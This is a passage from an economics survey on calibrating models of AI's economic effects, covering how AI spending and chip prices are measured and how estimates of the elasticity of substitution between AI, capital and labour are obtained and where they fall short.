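Their own solution is to adjust the share parameters to match outside evidence. They use data on trade between many pairs of countries to estimate how much tariffs reduce trade, controlling for distance and cultural and political ties. An AI modeller could try something similar with industries that already use AI heavily, but would have to assume that other industries will follow the same pattern.

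Some small AI cost shares should stay small even when the price of AI falls. Komorowska, Kuiper and van Tongeren point out in *Sharing Gravity* that import shares should respond to a tariff cut only if trade barriers were the main reason the shares were small. Similarly, a hospital may spend little on AI because it is expensive, because liability rules discourage its use, or because AI cannot yet do the work. A fall in price removes only the first obstacle, but the base-year accounts look the same in all three cases.

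Energy models have a similar difficulty with new technologies. In *Constant elasticity of substitution functions for energy modeling*, Kaya, Csala and Sgouridis (2017) argue that climate-economy models built on CES functions tend to preserve the share of conventional energy and underestimate sources that start small. Sgouridis, Kaya and Csala (2016) had also argued, in *Switching Economics for Physics and the Carbon Price Inflation*, that CES functions fail to match the S-shaped curves of past energy transitions, in which a new technology spreads slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

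That second criticism is too broad. When there are two inputs, σ is above one and one input's relative price falls at a steady rate, that input's cost share follows an S-curve exactly, as in the 15-year path described above. But the share changes only while the relative price changes, which is a more serious weakness because a complete transition then requires a price change that never stops. This supports the argument of Sgouridis and colleagues that the ever-rising carbon prices in climate models result partly from the function.

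### What counts as spending on AI

The 1 percent share in these examples is an assumption, and modellers cannot replace it with a measured figure from the national accounts. Bontadini and colleagues explain that the accounts have no separate line for AI. Spending on it is spread across software, computing equipment and data.

Input–output tables, which show what industries buy from each other, have a related gap. Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach (2016), in *Quantitative Trade Models*, note that such tables typically show how much machinery the United States imports from Canada but not which American industries use it. A table may likewise show what banks pay for computer services but not how much of that is for AI.

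AI's measured share of spending also depends on how AI is defined. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that in 2025 firms and consumers worldwide spent about $72 billion on AI applications, models, tools and cloud services, which was 6 percent of the software market. Including the extra that customers pay for AI features and agents in existing software almost triples the share, to about 17 percent. These are rough estimates from company reports and industry data.

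Cloud computing creates a further problem, because statisticians record capital in the industry that owns it, even when another industry uses it. If a retailer buys its own servers to run AI, statisticians record an investment, and the servers' earnings count as capital income in retail. If it pays a cloud provider for the same service, the payment counts as an intermediate input, like electricity or packaging. Bontadini and colleagues argue that such payments are effectively rent for the cloud provider's capital.

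Suppose the retailer pays 100 in wages, earns 1 on its own AI capital and pays 4 for cloud AI services. In the accounts, its AI capital income is 1 percent of wages, but the economically relevant figure includes the cloud payments and is 5 percent. In a model with AI and labour as the only inputs and σ = 2, a 90 percent fall in the price of AI would cut the retailer's costs by 8 percent if the model is fitted to the first figure and by 30 percent if it is fitted to the second.

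The missing 4 appears in the cloud provider's profits, so capital income there looks too high. Bontadini and colleagues show that the two errors roughly cancel in the economy-wide total, unless providers earn profits from market power. They do not cancel in a CGE model, which calibrates each industry separately. The error also makes the estimated σ too low if firms move to the cloud while AI gets cheaper, because the recorded AI share in the industries that use it rises by less than the true share.

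The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international statistical standard, solves part of the problem. According to Bontadini and colleagues, a long contract for dedicated cloud hardware now counts as investment by the user if the user bears the operating risk. Software licences of a year or more also count as the user's assets, even when the software runs in the cloud. But firms buy AI mainly through per-token payments, ordinary model subscriptions and short-term computing, which all remain intermediate inputs.

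A modeller can work around the lack of a line for AI in the accounts by building AI from products that the accounts do record. Lennox and Dixon assemble AI services from information technology goods and services, electricity and other utilities. They derive the extent of AI use from scores that rate how suitable each occupation's tasks are for AI, so their simulation depends on those scores rather than on how much firms spent on AI in the base year.

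### Measuring the price and stock of AI capital

Measuring AI as capital requires a price index that adjusts for quality, because a chip released in 2024 does far more than one released in 2013. Luduvice and Pinheiro built an index from data that the research group Epoch AI collected on AI accelerators, the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. They used a hedonic regression, which explains each chip's release price by its year of release and its characteristics, in this case computing speed, memory and maximum power use. The year effects show how the price of a chip of given quality changed.

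The index of quality-adjusted chip prices, set to 1 in 2019, fell from 10.7 in 2013 to 0.34 in 2024, a drop of 97 percent, or about 27 percent a year. Prices were available for only 56 chips released since 2013, and the main regression used 53 of them. Luduvice and Pinheiro then dropped the most overpriced tenth of the chips and re-estimated the regression.

The estimated change in prices depends on which measures of quality the regression includes. In the regressions before this trimming, controlling for speed alone implies that prices in 2024 were about the same as in 2019. Adding memory implies a fall of about half, and adding power use implies a fall of about two-thirds. The fuller regressions explain much more of the variation in prices (an adjusted R² of 0.70 and 0.73, against 0.32), which is a good reason to prefer them. The exact rate of decline is still uncertain because the sample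 has so few chips.

Luduvice and Pinheiro built the capital stock with the perpetual inventory method, which adds each year's investment to what remains of earlier investment:

stock this year = (1 − 0.156) × stock last year + investment this year

They divided investment by the price index, set the stock to zero in 2012, and assumed that 15.6 percent of it wears out each year. The stock rose from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024, in 2019 dollars. Because prices fell by 85 percent over that period, the stock's value at each year's prices rose much less, from about $34 billion to $212 billion.

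The investment figures are the weakest part of this calculation. They come from Stanford's AI Index and cover money going into AI companies through mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes, private investment and public offerings. A merger changes who owns existing assets without creating new ones, and start-ups spend much of their funding on salaries. The figures also leave out chips that a large cloud company buys from its own revenue. Dividing this funding by a price index for chips gives a series that may follow the growth of AI reasonably well but is a poor guide to its level. For comparison, Bontadini and colleagues put worldwide sales of AI chips at about $180 billion in 2025 alone.

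Because the series for this stock is too short, Luduvice and Pinheiro estimated their production function using American investment in computers and peripherals. They obtained an AI weight of 2.4 percent within the nest that combines AI with graduates and equipment. This investment includes ordinary office computers, which biases the weight upward, but excludes software and trained models, which biases it downward.

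To get from a capital stock to a cost share, the modeller also needs the rental price, which is the cost of using the capital for a year. It covers the owner's return, the replacement of what wears out and the loss in value as new chips become cheaper. With a 5 percent return, 15.6 percent depreciation and constant prices, $100 of AI hardware costs about $21 a year. If prices also fall by 27 percent a year, it costs about $48, so counting the falling price more than doubles AI's cost share. (The rental formula in Bontadini and colleagues' April 2026 draft subtracts the loss from falling prices, but the standard formula they derive it from implies adding it.) In Luduvice and Pinheiro's calibrated economy, income from AI is 1.3 percent of output, but this excludes the loss because the model holds AI's price constant.

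Prices for AI services don't need this conversion, because a price per token is already a rental price. Bontadini and colleagues collected launch prices for 21 leading models released between March 2023 and March 2026 and fitted a trend to 19 of them. They estimated that the price of a token fell by 24.5 percent a year, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 46 percent to a rise of 6 percent. When they divided each price by the model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, the estimated fall was 38.5 percent a year, with an interval from 14 to 56 percent.

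The capability adjustment is hard to interpret because the index's reference points, 130 for one model and 150 for another, are a convention. Adding 100 to every score would leave the differences between models unchanged, but the adjusted price would fall more slowly. The direction of the adjustment is plausible, since newer models can do more per token, but the figure of 38.5 percent depends on where the scale starts.

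### Moving the base year

If the CES function and its σ were correct and technology did not change, the choice of base year would not matter. A model calibrated to 2018 would predict the AI share observed in 2024, and recalibrating it to 2024 would give the same function. Luduvice and Pinheiro's series show how much the choice can matter in practice. Between 2018 and 2024 the stock of AI capital grew about 42-fold while its price fell by 85 percent, so spending on AI grew about sixfold if rental prices moved with purchase prices.

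If an activity's spending on AI followed this pattern, its wage bill stayed the same, and AI made up 1 percent of its costs in 2024, then AI made up about 0.16 percent in 2018. The table shows the cost saving that each base year implies if AI's price falls by another 90 percent after 2024. The model calibrated to 2018 also includes the earlier 85 percent fall.

| σ | Cost saving after 2024, base year 2018 | Cost saving after 2024, base year 2024 |
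|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 9% | 8% |
| 4 | 85% | 55% |

With σ = 0.5, moving the base year from 2018 to 2024 makes the predicted saving about 16 times as large. With σ = 4, it makes the saving smaller, because the model calibrated to 2018 predicts that AI will account for about a third of costs by 2024, while the actual share is 1 percent. The two base years give nearly the same saving at σ = 2, because a value close to 2 would explain the change in prices and quantities between the two years if nothing else changed.

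This does not make 2 a good estimate of σ, because AI became able to do many more tasks between 2018 and 2024, which would raise spending on it at any σ, and because the investment series measures funding. With a σ near 0.9, as Luduvice and Pinheiro estimated, the fall in price would explain only about a fivefold increase in AI relative to labour. A shift in technology or errors in the data would have to explain the rest of the 42-fold increase.

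Raising AI's weight directly is a questionable way to represent wider use of AI, because it can lower output. When Luduvice and Pinheiro doubled the weight from 2.4 to 4.8 percent without changing AI's price, long-run output fell by 1.9 percent. Halving the price instead raised output by 1 percent, and doing both left output almost unchanged. They say output fell because the economy had to rely more on a scarce input, and suggest that the higher weight could represent AI becoming easier to deploy or chief executives promoting it. But a firm that minimises its costs would not adopt a method that yields less from the same inputs.

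Calibrating to a later base year differs from raising θ alone, because the recorded quantity of AI rises too. In calibrated share form, raising θ alone doesn't change output at the base-year ratio of AI to labour. It lowers output if the ratio is below its base-year level and raises output if the ratio is above it. The sign of the effect therefore depends on which base year the modeller chose.

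## Elasticities borrowed from older capital and labour

A modeller can calculate the weights in a production function from base-year accounts, but not the elasticity of substitution, σ. Most CGE models take σ between capital and labour from studies of earlier machinery, buildings and computers, as do several models of AI.

### Where modellers get the number

Many trade modellers use the Global Trade Analysis Project (GTAP) database, which supplies elasticities along with the accounts. It gives each sector one elasticity of substitution among land, labour and capital. The standard values are above one in most of manufacturing and services and well below one in farming and mining. All capital in a sector shares the same value, so a modeller who adds AI to the capital stock gives it, by default, the same elasticity as machinery and buildings.

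Models built for AI also use borrowed elasticities. Toledo and Montes-Rojas cite a range of 0.5 to 0.8 for information technology and labour in the United States, which they attribute to a 2022 paper by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. They also simulate higher values because σ may be well above one for tasks that machines can take over. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* draws on research about automation, and its main result depends on the choice of σ. Cheaper AI reduces demand for formal workers if it substitutes for them and increases formal employment if it complements them.

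The borrowed values differ enough to change a model's results. In the earlier example, where an activity spends 10 percent of its costs on AI, halving the price of AI reduces labour per unit of output by 1.7 percent when σ is 0.3, by 5.9 percent when it is 0.9 and by 8.9 percent when it is 1.25. Each of these values of σ has some support in published research on older capital.

### Sixty years of estimates

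Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 published studies. The mean is 0.9 when each study has equal weight, which seems to justify the common Cobb–Douglas assumption of σ = 1. About three-quarters of the estimates lie between 0 and 1, 21 percent are above 1, and 4 percent are negative, which makes little theoretical sense.

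Publication bias makes this mean too high. Suppose the true value is 0.5 and the data are noisy, so that some regressions give −0.3 and others 1.3. A researcher who gets −0.3 knows that something is wrong and tries another specification, but 1.3 looks plausible and goes into the paper. The noisier the data, the larger the resulting error. Gechert and colleagues therefore fitted the line

estimate = σ₀ + γ × standard error.

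Without selective reporting, γ should be zero, but the estimate was about 0.9. The intercept σ₀, the value to expect from a perfectly precise study, was 0.5, and four more flexible methods gave values between 0.43 and 0.55. There were 30 estimates just above the usual threshold for statistical significance and only 9 just below it.

Estimates and standard errors could be correlated simply because the methods that yield high values are also imprecise. Gechert and colleagues allowed for this by using only the part of the standard error that sample size explains. The corrected mean fell further, to 0.3, so this possibility does not justify the higher average.

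They also arrived at 0.3 by predicting the result of a study that follows best practice, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 0.6. Two preferences are enough to produce this figure: comparing industries instead of countries, and using the relationship between capital and its rental price instead of relying only on labour and wages. The second preference is debatable because rental prices are hard to measure, and random errors in a price pull the estimated response to it towards zero. This makes 0.5 a safer summary of the literature than 0.3, though neither figure supports Cobb–Douglas.

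Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, analysed 2,419 US estimates from 77 studies and also rejected Cobb–Douglas. They put the long-run elasticity for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87. Most industry estimates did not differ significantly from the economy-wide one, so the study offers little support for giving sectors very different values.

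### From plants to industries

Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, built up an elasticity for American manufacturing from census records of individual plants. They assumed that capital costs about the same across the country, while wages differ between local labour markets. These wage differences last for decades, so they should reveal how plants adjust in the long run. They regressed each plant's ratio of capital to labour costs on the local wage, both in logarithms, which gives a slope of σ − 1. If σ is 0.4, for example, plants facing a 10 percent higher wage use about 4 percent more capital per worker, and their ratio of capital to labour costs is about 6 percent lower.

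The plant-level estimates were mostly between 0.3 and 0.5. They would be misleading if high local wages reflected better technology or workers' unmeasured skills. Oberfield and Raval therefore isolated wage differences that come from how well other local industries are doing, or from climate and landscape. People accept lower pay to live somewhere pleasant. The estimates stayed between about 0.3 and 0.6.

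An industry can substitute more than its plants do. When wages rise, plants that rely heavily on capital gain a cost advantage and take customers from the others. In the simplest version of the model,

σ_industry = (1 − χ) σ_plant + χε,

where ε is the elasticity of demand for a single plant's product. The index χ measures how much capital intensity varies between plants. It is zero if they are all alike and one if some use only capital and the rest only labour. In the data χ averages about 0.1. Once the model includes materials, a value of about 2.9 replaces ε. A plant elasticity of 0.43 then gives 0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 2.9 = 0.68, which matches the average industry elasticity that Oberfield and Raval report for 1987. For manufacturing as a whole they found values between 0.5 and 0.7, depending on the year.

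A CGE model that treats each industry as one firm needs the industry-level elasticity. The plant-level elasticity leaves out customers moving between plants, and the elasticity for all manufacturing would lead to the double counting described earlier.

### Horizon, price variation and skill

Estimates also depend on how long firms have to adjust. When Oberfield and Raval followed the same plants over time, they found an elasticity of 0.21 in the short run and 0.34 in the long run. In Gechert and colleagues' data, explicitly short-run estimates are about 0.4 lower than long-run ones, other things equal. A modeller simulating the next three years should use a lower value than one simulating the next twenty.

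Estimates of σ also depend on where the price differences come from. Karabarbounis and Neiman, whose 2014 study documented the decline in labour's share of income, compared changes in the price of capital across countries and estimated σ at 1.25. If σ is above one, cheaper capital could explain the decline. But if firms in the countries where capital became cheaper also adopted more labour-saving technology for other reasons, the estimated effect of the price includes the effect of that technology. Gechert and colleagues find that estimates based on differences between industries are about 0.2 lower than those based on differences between countries. They also cite Andrew Glover and Jacob Short, who attribute the high value to bias. A value of 1.25 is worth testing in a model, but it is a poor central assumption.

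Some of the disagreement disappears when economists divide labour into more than one input. In a 2000 paper, Per Krusell, Lee Ohanian, José-Víctor Ríos-Rull and Giovanni Violante separated equipment from buildings and college graduates from other workers. Using American data from 1963 to 1992, they estimated an elasticity of about 0.67 between equipment and graduates and about 1.67 between equipment and other workers. Cheaper equipment therefore raised demand for graduates relative to other workers, an effect that a single elasticity for all labour would hide.

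Luduvice and Pinheiro's function, described earlier, adds AI to the same design. In *Automation*, a review of the field, Restrepo (2023) objects that the weights in Krusell and colleagues' function are fixed. The function can represent equipment becoming cheaper or more productive, but not machines taking over work that people used to do. If this was common between 1963 and 1992, the estimated elasticities may partly reflect it.

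### What one economy's history cannot reveal

This difficulty is more general. According to Oberfield and Raval, *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change* (Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez, 1978) proved that σ cannot be identified from a history of output, inputs and marginal products alone. Many combinations of σ and the bias of technical change fit the same history, where bias is the tendency of technical change to raise or lower demand for capital relative to labour at unchanged prices. The result covers the data that economists normally have, because marginal products equal input prices under competition.

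The CES function shows why. Let k be the annual growth of capital per worker and p the annual growth of the wage relative to the rental price of capital. Suppose technical change raises the efficiency of labour g percentage points a year faster than the efficiency of capital. Then

k = σp + (1 − σ)g,

and solving for σ gives

σ = (k − g)/(p − g).

Economists can observe k and p but not g. If capital per worker grows by 2 percent a year and the relative wage by 3 percent, the estimate depends on the trend they assume:

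| Assumed g (percentage points a year) | Implied σ |
|---|---|
| −3 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 2.00 |

Every row fits the data perfectly. A researcher who assumes that technical change favours neither input gets an elasticity of 0.67, while one who assumes that labour's efficiency grows 4 points faster than capital's finds that the two are gross substitutes.

If capital per worker and the relative wage both grow by 2 percent, σ is 1 for every assumed growth rate of labour efficiency, g, except 2 percent, at which any σ fits. Growth theory usually assumes this exception, with technical change making labour more efficient and wages rising at the same rate. León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman show in *Production technology estimates and balanced growth* that imposing strict assumptions of this kind can substantially bias the estimate of σ.

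More years of data do not solve the problem if the bias can change from year to year, because each year adds a new unknown. For any σ other than one, the researcher can calculate a value of g for every year that makes the function fit exactly. If g is constant, the researcher can estimate σ from fluctuations around the trend, but the estimate is only as reliable as that assumption.

Published results follow this pattern. According to Oberfield and Raval, in 1976 Ernst Berndt assumed neutral technical change and found an elasticity of one in American data, while later studies that allowed for bias found values from 0.5 to 0.9. Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010), however, in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, could recover both σ and the bias from simulated data under certain conditions by estimating the production function together with the input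 demands. It helped to express the function relative to a reference point, much as the calibrated share form does. But researchers who use this approach must still assume that technical change follows some regular path, which a sudden advance in AI is unlikely to do.

In their meta-analysis, Knoblach and colleagues find that these assumptions are the main reason estimates differ, while Gechert and colleagues find little systematic effect in theirs. The two findings may both be consistent with the formula, in which assuming a higher g lowers the estimate if capital per worker grows more slowly than the relative wage and raises it if capital per worker grows faster. The assumption could therefore change individual estimates a great deal and still have almost no effect on the average.

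Oberfield and Raval avoid the problem by comparing plants in the same year, so national technology is the same for all of them. Local technology could still vary with local wages, but their instruments address this risk. Their estimate is therefore the most credible one for ordinary capital in manufacturing.

### Would the number hold for AI?

The best argument for borrowing older estimates is that σ rose little, if at all, when computers spread. Oberfield and Raval's estimate for American manufacturing fell from 0.72 in 1987 to 0.54 in 2007. Gechert and colleagues find an upward trend of only 0.004 a year across the literature. If σ stayed below one through decades of computerisation, a modeller might reasonably expect it to stay there as AI spreads.

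However, these estimates cover all capital together, and AI was a negligible part of it. Suppose AI makes up 1 percent of capital costs and has an elasticity of 4 with labour, while all other capital has an elasticity of 0.5. The cost-weighted average is about 0.54. No study of total capital is precise enough to distinguish that from 0.5, so a stable overall elasticity is compatible with almost any value for AI.

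The price change is different too. Oberfield and Raval measured what plants do when labour becomes more expensive and the price of every kind of capital stays the same. Cheaper AI lowers the price of one kind of capital, and firms may respond by replacing other software or machinery as well as workers. The two price changes are certain to give the same elasticity only if every pair of inputs has the same elasticity of substitution, as in a single-level CES function. The price changes also differ in size. Wages may differ by tens of percent between American towns, whereas Luduvice and Pinheiro's index of AI chip prices fell by 97 percent in eleven years. Applying the borrowed elasticity to such a fall assumes that σ is constant far outside the range of the data.

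Restrepo's review helps show what would have to carry over from machine tools to AI. In a model where production consists of many tasks, σ depends partly on how easily a firm can make up for less of one task with more of another. This might well carry over, because a car needs the same design and assembly steps whoever performs them. But σ also depends on how much work firms would reassign between people and machines after a small change in price, and so on how many tasks cost about the same either way. For a machine tool these might be cutting and drilling jobs, and for AI, drafting contracts or answering customers. It would be a coincidence if the two technologies had equally many such tasks. Krusell and colleagues' results are another reason to doubt that σ carries over, because they found that the elasticity for equipment varied greatly with workers' education, and AI may affect graduates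 and other workers in a different pattern.

Even if all of this carried over, a borrowed σ would describe only the response to prices, and other forces can matter more. In American manufacturing, labour's share of income fell from about 73 percent in 1970 to 55 percent in 2011, while labour became more expensive relative to capital. With σ between 0.5 and 0.7 and fixed technology, labour's share should have risen. Oberfield and Raval attribute a decline of about 20 percentage points between 1970 and 2010 to the bias of technical change, which they define broadly enough to include automation and offshoring. Changes in the prices of capital and labour offset only part of that decline.

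Restrepo's explanation is that automation can lower labour's share whether σ is above or below one, because it transfers tasks to machines instead of only making existing machines cheaper. Even with the right elasticity, a CGE model of 1970 that simulated only cheaper equipment would therefore have predicted the wrong direction for labour's share, although economists estimated σ from those same machines.

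Innovation may respond to prices, for example if high wages encourage inventors to look for ways to save labour. Oberfield and Raval show that if an elasticity is below one, including this response would bring it closer to one but not above it, so ordinary capital and labour would not become gross substitutes. This adjustment does not cover advances in AI that happen for reasons other than prices.

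The borrowed figures are still useful for the part of the production function they describe. A value between 0.5 and 0.7 is reasonable for physical capital and labour in manufacturing. The older estimates do not justify a central value for AI and labour. A modeller with no other estimates should at least report results for σ both below and above one.

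## Estimates made for AI itself

AI's effect on wages depends partly on the elasticity of substitution between human and robotic labour, as DeCanio argued in *Robots and humans* (2016). Ten years later, few economists have tried to measure such an elasticity with data on AI. Luduvice and Pinheiro have made the most complete attempt, estimating an elasticity of 0.89 between AI and the composite of graduates and equipment in the United States.

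### An elasticity inferred from returns on computers

Luduvice and Pinheiro used annual American data for 1963 to 2024. Some of their equations need values from the year before or after, so they lost the first and last years and kept 60. They used computers and peripherals as a proxy for AI capital. The AI equations apply only from 2013, which leaves 11 annual observations. From 2013 they also removed computers from the equipment series to avoid counting them twice.

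Luduvice and Pinheiro estimated the function with the generalised method of moments, which finds the parameters that come closest to satisfying a set of conditions that should hold on average if the model is right. For example, the function predicts graduates' total pay relative to that of other workers. The prediction will be wrong in any one year, but the errors should average zero and be unrelated to, say, last year's price of equipment. Luduvice and Pinheiro used 22 such conditions to estimate seven parameters. The conditions cover relative pay, labour's share of income, output, the demand for graduates, and the quantity of each kind of capital and its return.

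Besides the 0.89 for AI, they found an elasticity of 0.24 between graduates and equipment, so firms use the two in nearly fixed proportions. The elasticity between workers without a degree and everything in the graduates' nest, including AI, was 2.7, and AI's weight in that nest was 2.4 percent. Krusell and colleagues' corresponding values, estimated without AI, were 0.67 and 1.67, so estimates of even the older elasticities differ widely.

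The figure of 0.89 comes largely from a comparison of returns. An investor can buy computers or buildings, and will favour whichever pays more until the two returns are equal. The return on a dollar of AI capital is

F_A/P + (1 − d) × P′/P,

where F_A is the output that one more unit of AI adds, P is its price this year, P′ is its price next year and d is the fraction that wears out. Luduvice and Pinheiro require this to match the return on buildings. When computers get cheaper, a dollar buys more of them, so investors accumulate computers until each one adds little enough output to make the returns equal again. The higher σ is, the more computers they have to accumulate.

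The implications for income follow from the CES function. With A for AI, M for the composite of graduates and equipment, and μ for the weight on M,

AI income / M income = ((1 − μ)/μ) × (A/M)^λ, where λ = 1 − 1/σ.

The estimate of λ is −0.118, so if AI grows tenfold relative to the composite, its relative income falls by 24 percent. With σ = 1 it would not change, and with σ = 1.1 it would rise by 23 percent. An error of about a quarter in the growth of AI's income would be enough to make complements look as if σ were 1. Nobody observes this income directly, so Luduvice and Pinheiro infer it from prices, depreciation and the return that investors require.

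The method also assumes that investors bought the right amount of AI capital. In a boom, they may buy hardware for profits that arrive years later or never. The stock of AI capital is then larger than its current contribution to output justifies, and the estimate of σ is too high.

### How firmly the data put σ below one

The standard error of λ is 0.010, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval for σ of 0.88 to 0.91. This interval leaves out uncertainty in two other parameters, the exponent on buildings and the exponent on all other inputs together. Luduvice and Pinheiro calculate both from outside figures for the required return on capital and the share of profits in output. Allowing for uncertainty in those figures makes the standard error about four times as large and widens the interval for σ to roughly 0.84 to 0.96, still below one.

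They also ran a bootstrap, re-estimating the model on 500 artificial data sets assembled from five-year blocks of the original data in calendar order. The elasticity was below one in all 500, and the interval was 0.76 to 0.95.

That unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems, because each search for the best fit started from a value of σ below one. The program also excluded values between about 0.95 and 1.05, where its calculations become unstable, so a search could finish above one only by skipping over that range. Luduvice and Pinheiro acknowledge in a footnote that the bootstrap does not directly explore values above one. Another check provides better evidence. They fixed λ at 24 values between −0.5 and 0.5 and re-estimated the other parameters each time. The fit was best at −0.115, and they report that positive values fitted substantially worse. The main estimate also came from searches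 that started on both sides of one.

With the blocks in random order, only 93 of 500 samples in one version and 191 of 500 in another gave a usable estimate, meaning one away from the limits of the search. The many failures are unsurprising because random order destroys the trends in prices and quantities, but they show how much the result depends on those trends. If AI became able to do more work between 2013 and 2024, the trends partly reflect new technology, and a model with a fixed weight on AI overstates σ.

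Luduvice and Pinheiro also found that dropping any one of the AI conditions hardly changed the estimate. Dropping any one of the conditions on relative pay, labour's share or the level of output moved it to the edge of the excluded range around one. They conclude that the AI conditions and the labour-market conditions jointly identify the complementarity. But the conditions on pay, labour's share and output cover all 60 years, 49 of which come before the first AI condition applies, so the sign of the AI result depends heavily on data from before modern AI.

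The most revealing test changes the year in which the AI conditions begin.

| AI conditions begin in | σ between "AI" and the composite |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 0.894 |
| 2000 | 0.924 |
| 2005 | 0.902 |
| 2013 | 0.894 |

Luduvice and Pinheiro present this stability as a sign of robustness, and statistically it is. It also suggests that the estimate of 0.89 is not specific to AI and is best read as an elasticity for computers in general. In 1995 firms used computers for spreadsheets, databases and accounts, yet treating those machines as AI gives the same elasticity to three decimal places.

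### Income shares and unmeasured reorganisation

A more direct approach would regress AI's income relative to labour's on the wage relative to the price of AI, both in logarithms. As in Oberfield and Raval's comparison of plants, the slope is σ − 1. Bontadini and colleagues set out this relationship but do not rely on it for their own estimates, partly because the accounts do not record most investment in organisational capital, such as redesigning processes and training staff. Firms get little from AI until they have made that investment.

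Suppose the long-run σ is 1.5 and the price of AI halves relative to the wage. Once firms have reorganised, their spending on AI relative to labour is 41 percent higher. If they have made only a third of the adjustment (in logarithms), it is 29 percent lower, and the regression gives a σ of 0.5. An economist would then classify AI and labour as complements although they are substitutes in the long run. Growing AI capability biases the estimate in the opposite direction, and no one knows which bias is larger.

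Another difficulty is that a few companies make most of the investment in AI. Bontadini and colleagues find that software capital's share of income in the United States has risen sharply since 2017, but mostly within the industries that produce software. An economy-wide regression would therefore mainly describe the companies that make AI.

For their own estimates, they excluded the information and communication industry. The data predate generative AI and cover nine industries in the United States and eleven European countries. They averaged annual changes over 1998–2007 and 2011–2019 to avoid the financial crisis and the pandemic. They related changes in each input's share of cost to changes in the prices of all inputs, and allowed each share its own trend to account for technical change. The inputs were labour, information and communication technology (ICT, including software), other physical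 capital, and other intangible assets.

With several inputs, a change in one price can affect all of them, so Bontadini and colleagues use the Morishima elasticity. It is the percentage change in the ratio of input i to input j when the price of j rises by one percent, with output and the other prices constant:

M_ij = η_ij − η_jj.

Here η_ij is the percentage change in the use of i, and η_jj the percentage change in the use of j itself. If M_ij is below one, a fall in the price of j lowers spending on j relative to spending on i. Unlike σ in a two-input function, the Morishima elasticity depends on which price changes:

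| Price that rises by 1% | Change in ICT use | Change in labour use | Morishima elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICT | −0.58% | +0.02% | 0.59 |
| Labour | +0.24% | −0.15% | 0.39 |

Nearly all of the 0.59 reflects firms changing how much ICT they use. A 10 percent fall in the price of ICT would reduce labour per unit of output by only about 0.2 percent.

All twelve Morishima elasticities are below one, ranging from 0.38 to 0.89. The estimates also vary with the definition of digital capital. With all other inputs merged into one, the elasticity was 0.82 for ICT but 0.39 for software alone. The tables give no standard errors, so it is hard to tell how much of this difference is noise.

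Luduvice and Pinheiro's results can be put on the same scale. In their function, a change in the price of AI has a Morishima elasticity of 0.89 for graduates relative to AI. For other workers it is a weighted average of the inner and outer elasticities,

0.976 × 0.894 + 0.024 × 2.7 = 0.94.

Both studies therefore imply that when computing gets cheaper, its income falls relative to labour's, but they differ on how much. Halving the price of AI reduces its income relative to workers' by 4 percent if the elasticity is 0.94, and by 25 percent if it is 0.59.

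Neither set of estimates is safe to extrapolate to very large price changes. Bontadini and colleagues simulated the price of ICT falling by 10 percent a year, and ICT's share of cost reached zero within 30 years. They compare this to the shrinking share of agriculture. But a share of exactly zero would mean that firms stop using computers just as they become almost free, so the fitted equations must fail well before then. Bontadini and colleagues describe their estimates as an order-of-magnitude guide and warn that AI could change how firms combine tasks, which could push the elasticities above one.

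### Researchers and computing power at four AI companies

Companies that develop AI spend heavily on both chips and people, so they are an obvious place to look for an elasticity of substitution between the two. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to find out whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without more chips. If research needs computing power and thinking in fairly fixed proportions, a shortage of chips would hold research back.

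They regressed the ratio of research computing to employees on the ratio of wages to the rental price of computing, both in logarithms, so the slope is σ. Using 27 observations, each for one company in one year between 2014 and 2024, they estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. A second version assumes that research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models. Such experiments take more computing power as models grow, so this version also controls for the computing power used in training. The estimate fell to −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

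Much of this contrast comes from the data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was one third of training computing in every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Training computing therefore appears on both sides of the second regression and explains almost all the variation by construction. This leaves little for prices to explain, which pushes the estimate towards zero whatever the true σ. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the assumption could make this estimate badly wrong.

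The higher estimate has a different weakness. The regression attributes all of the growth in computing power to its falling price, but companies also bought more because larger models turned out to work better. Even a reliable estimate would be of little use for studying most jobs, because the chips in this study run experiments that researchers design, which is different from software answering customers in place of a call-centre agent.

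### Numbers that measure something else

Several studies of AI and work report figures that look like an elasticity between AI and labour. *The Macroeconomic effects of generative AI* (Katz and Jung, 2026) comes closest in form. It fits a two-level CES function to quarterly data for 67 countries, one of the few attempts to do so with data on AI use. The inner nest combines groups of workers, for example by education, and the outer function combines all labour with physical capital. AI enters as a multiplier on each group's productivity rather than as an input. The multiplier is e^(δ × visits), where visits are the total visits to the websites of ChatGPT and five other AI tools, and δ measures the effect. The function has no elasticity between AI and labour because it includes neither a quantity of AI that firms can substitute for labour nor a price for AI.

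Katz and Jung's elasticities describe older relationships, such as the one between labour and physical capital. When they divide workers by education, this elasticity is 0.63 before the release of ChatGPT and 0.58 afterwards, which they take as a sign that AI has made capital and labour more complementary. However, the change in the underlying parameter is only about half its standard error. They also divide workers by working hours, type of contract and economic vulnerability, and only the division by hours shows a clear drop, from 0.74 to 0.58.

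Their estimates of δ are positive for nearly every group of workers, and they find no significant differences between groups. The size of the effect is much less certain. The production function implies that AI raised GDP by 0.008 percent in the average country between late 2022 and mid-2025. A separate comparison of countries with more and less AI use puts the gain in output per worker at 2.5 to 5.7 percent, which is hundreds of times larger. One possible reason is that the comparison uses visits per inhabitant while the production function uses total visits, so ten million visits raise productivity by the same percentage in Malta as in India in the production function.

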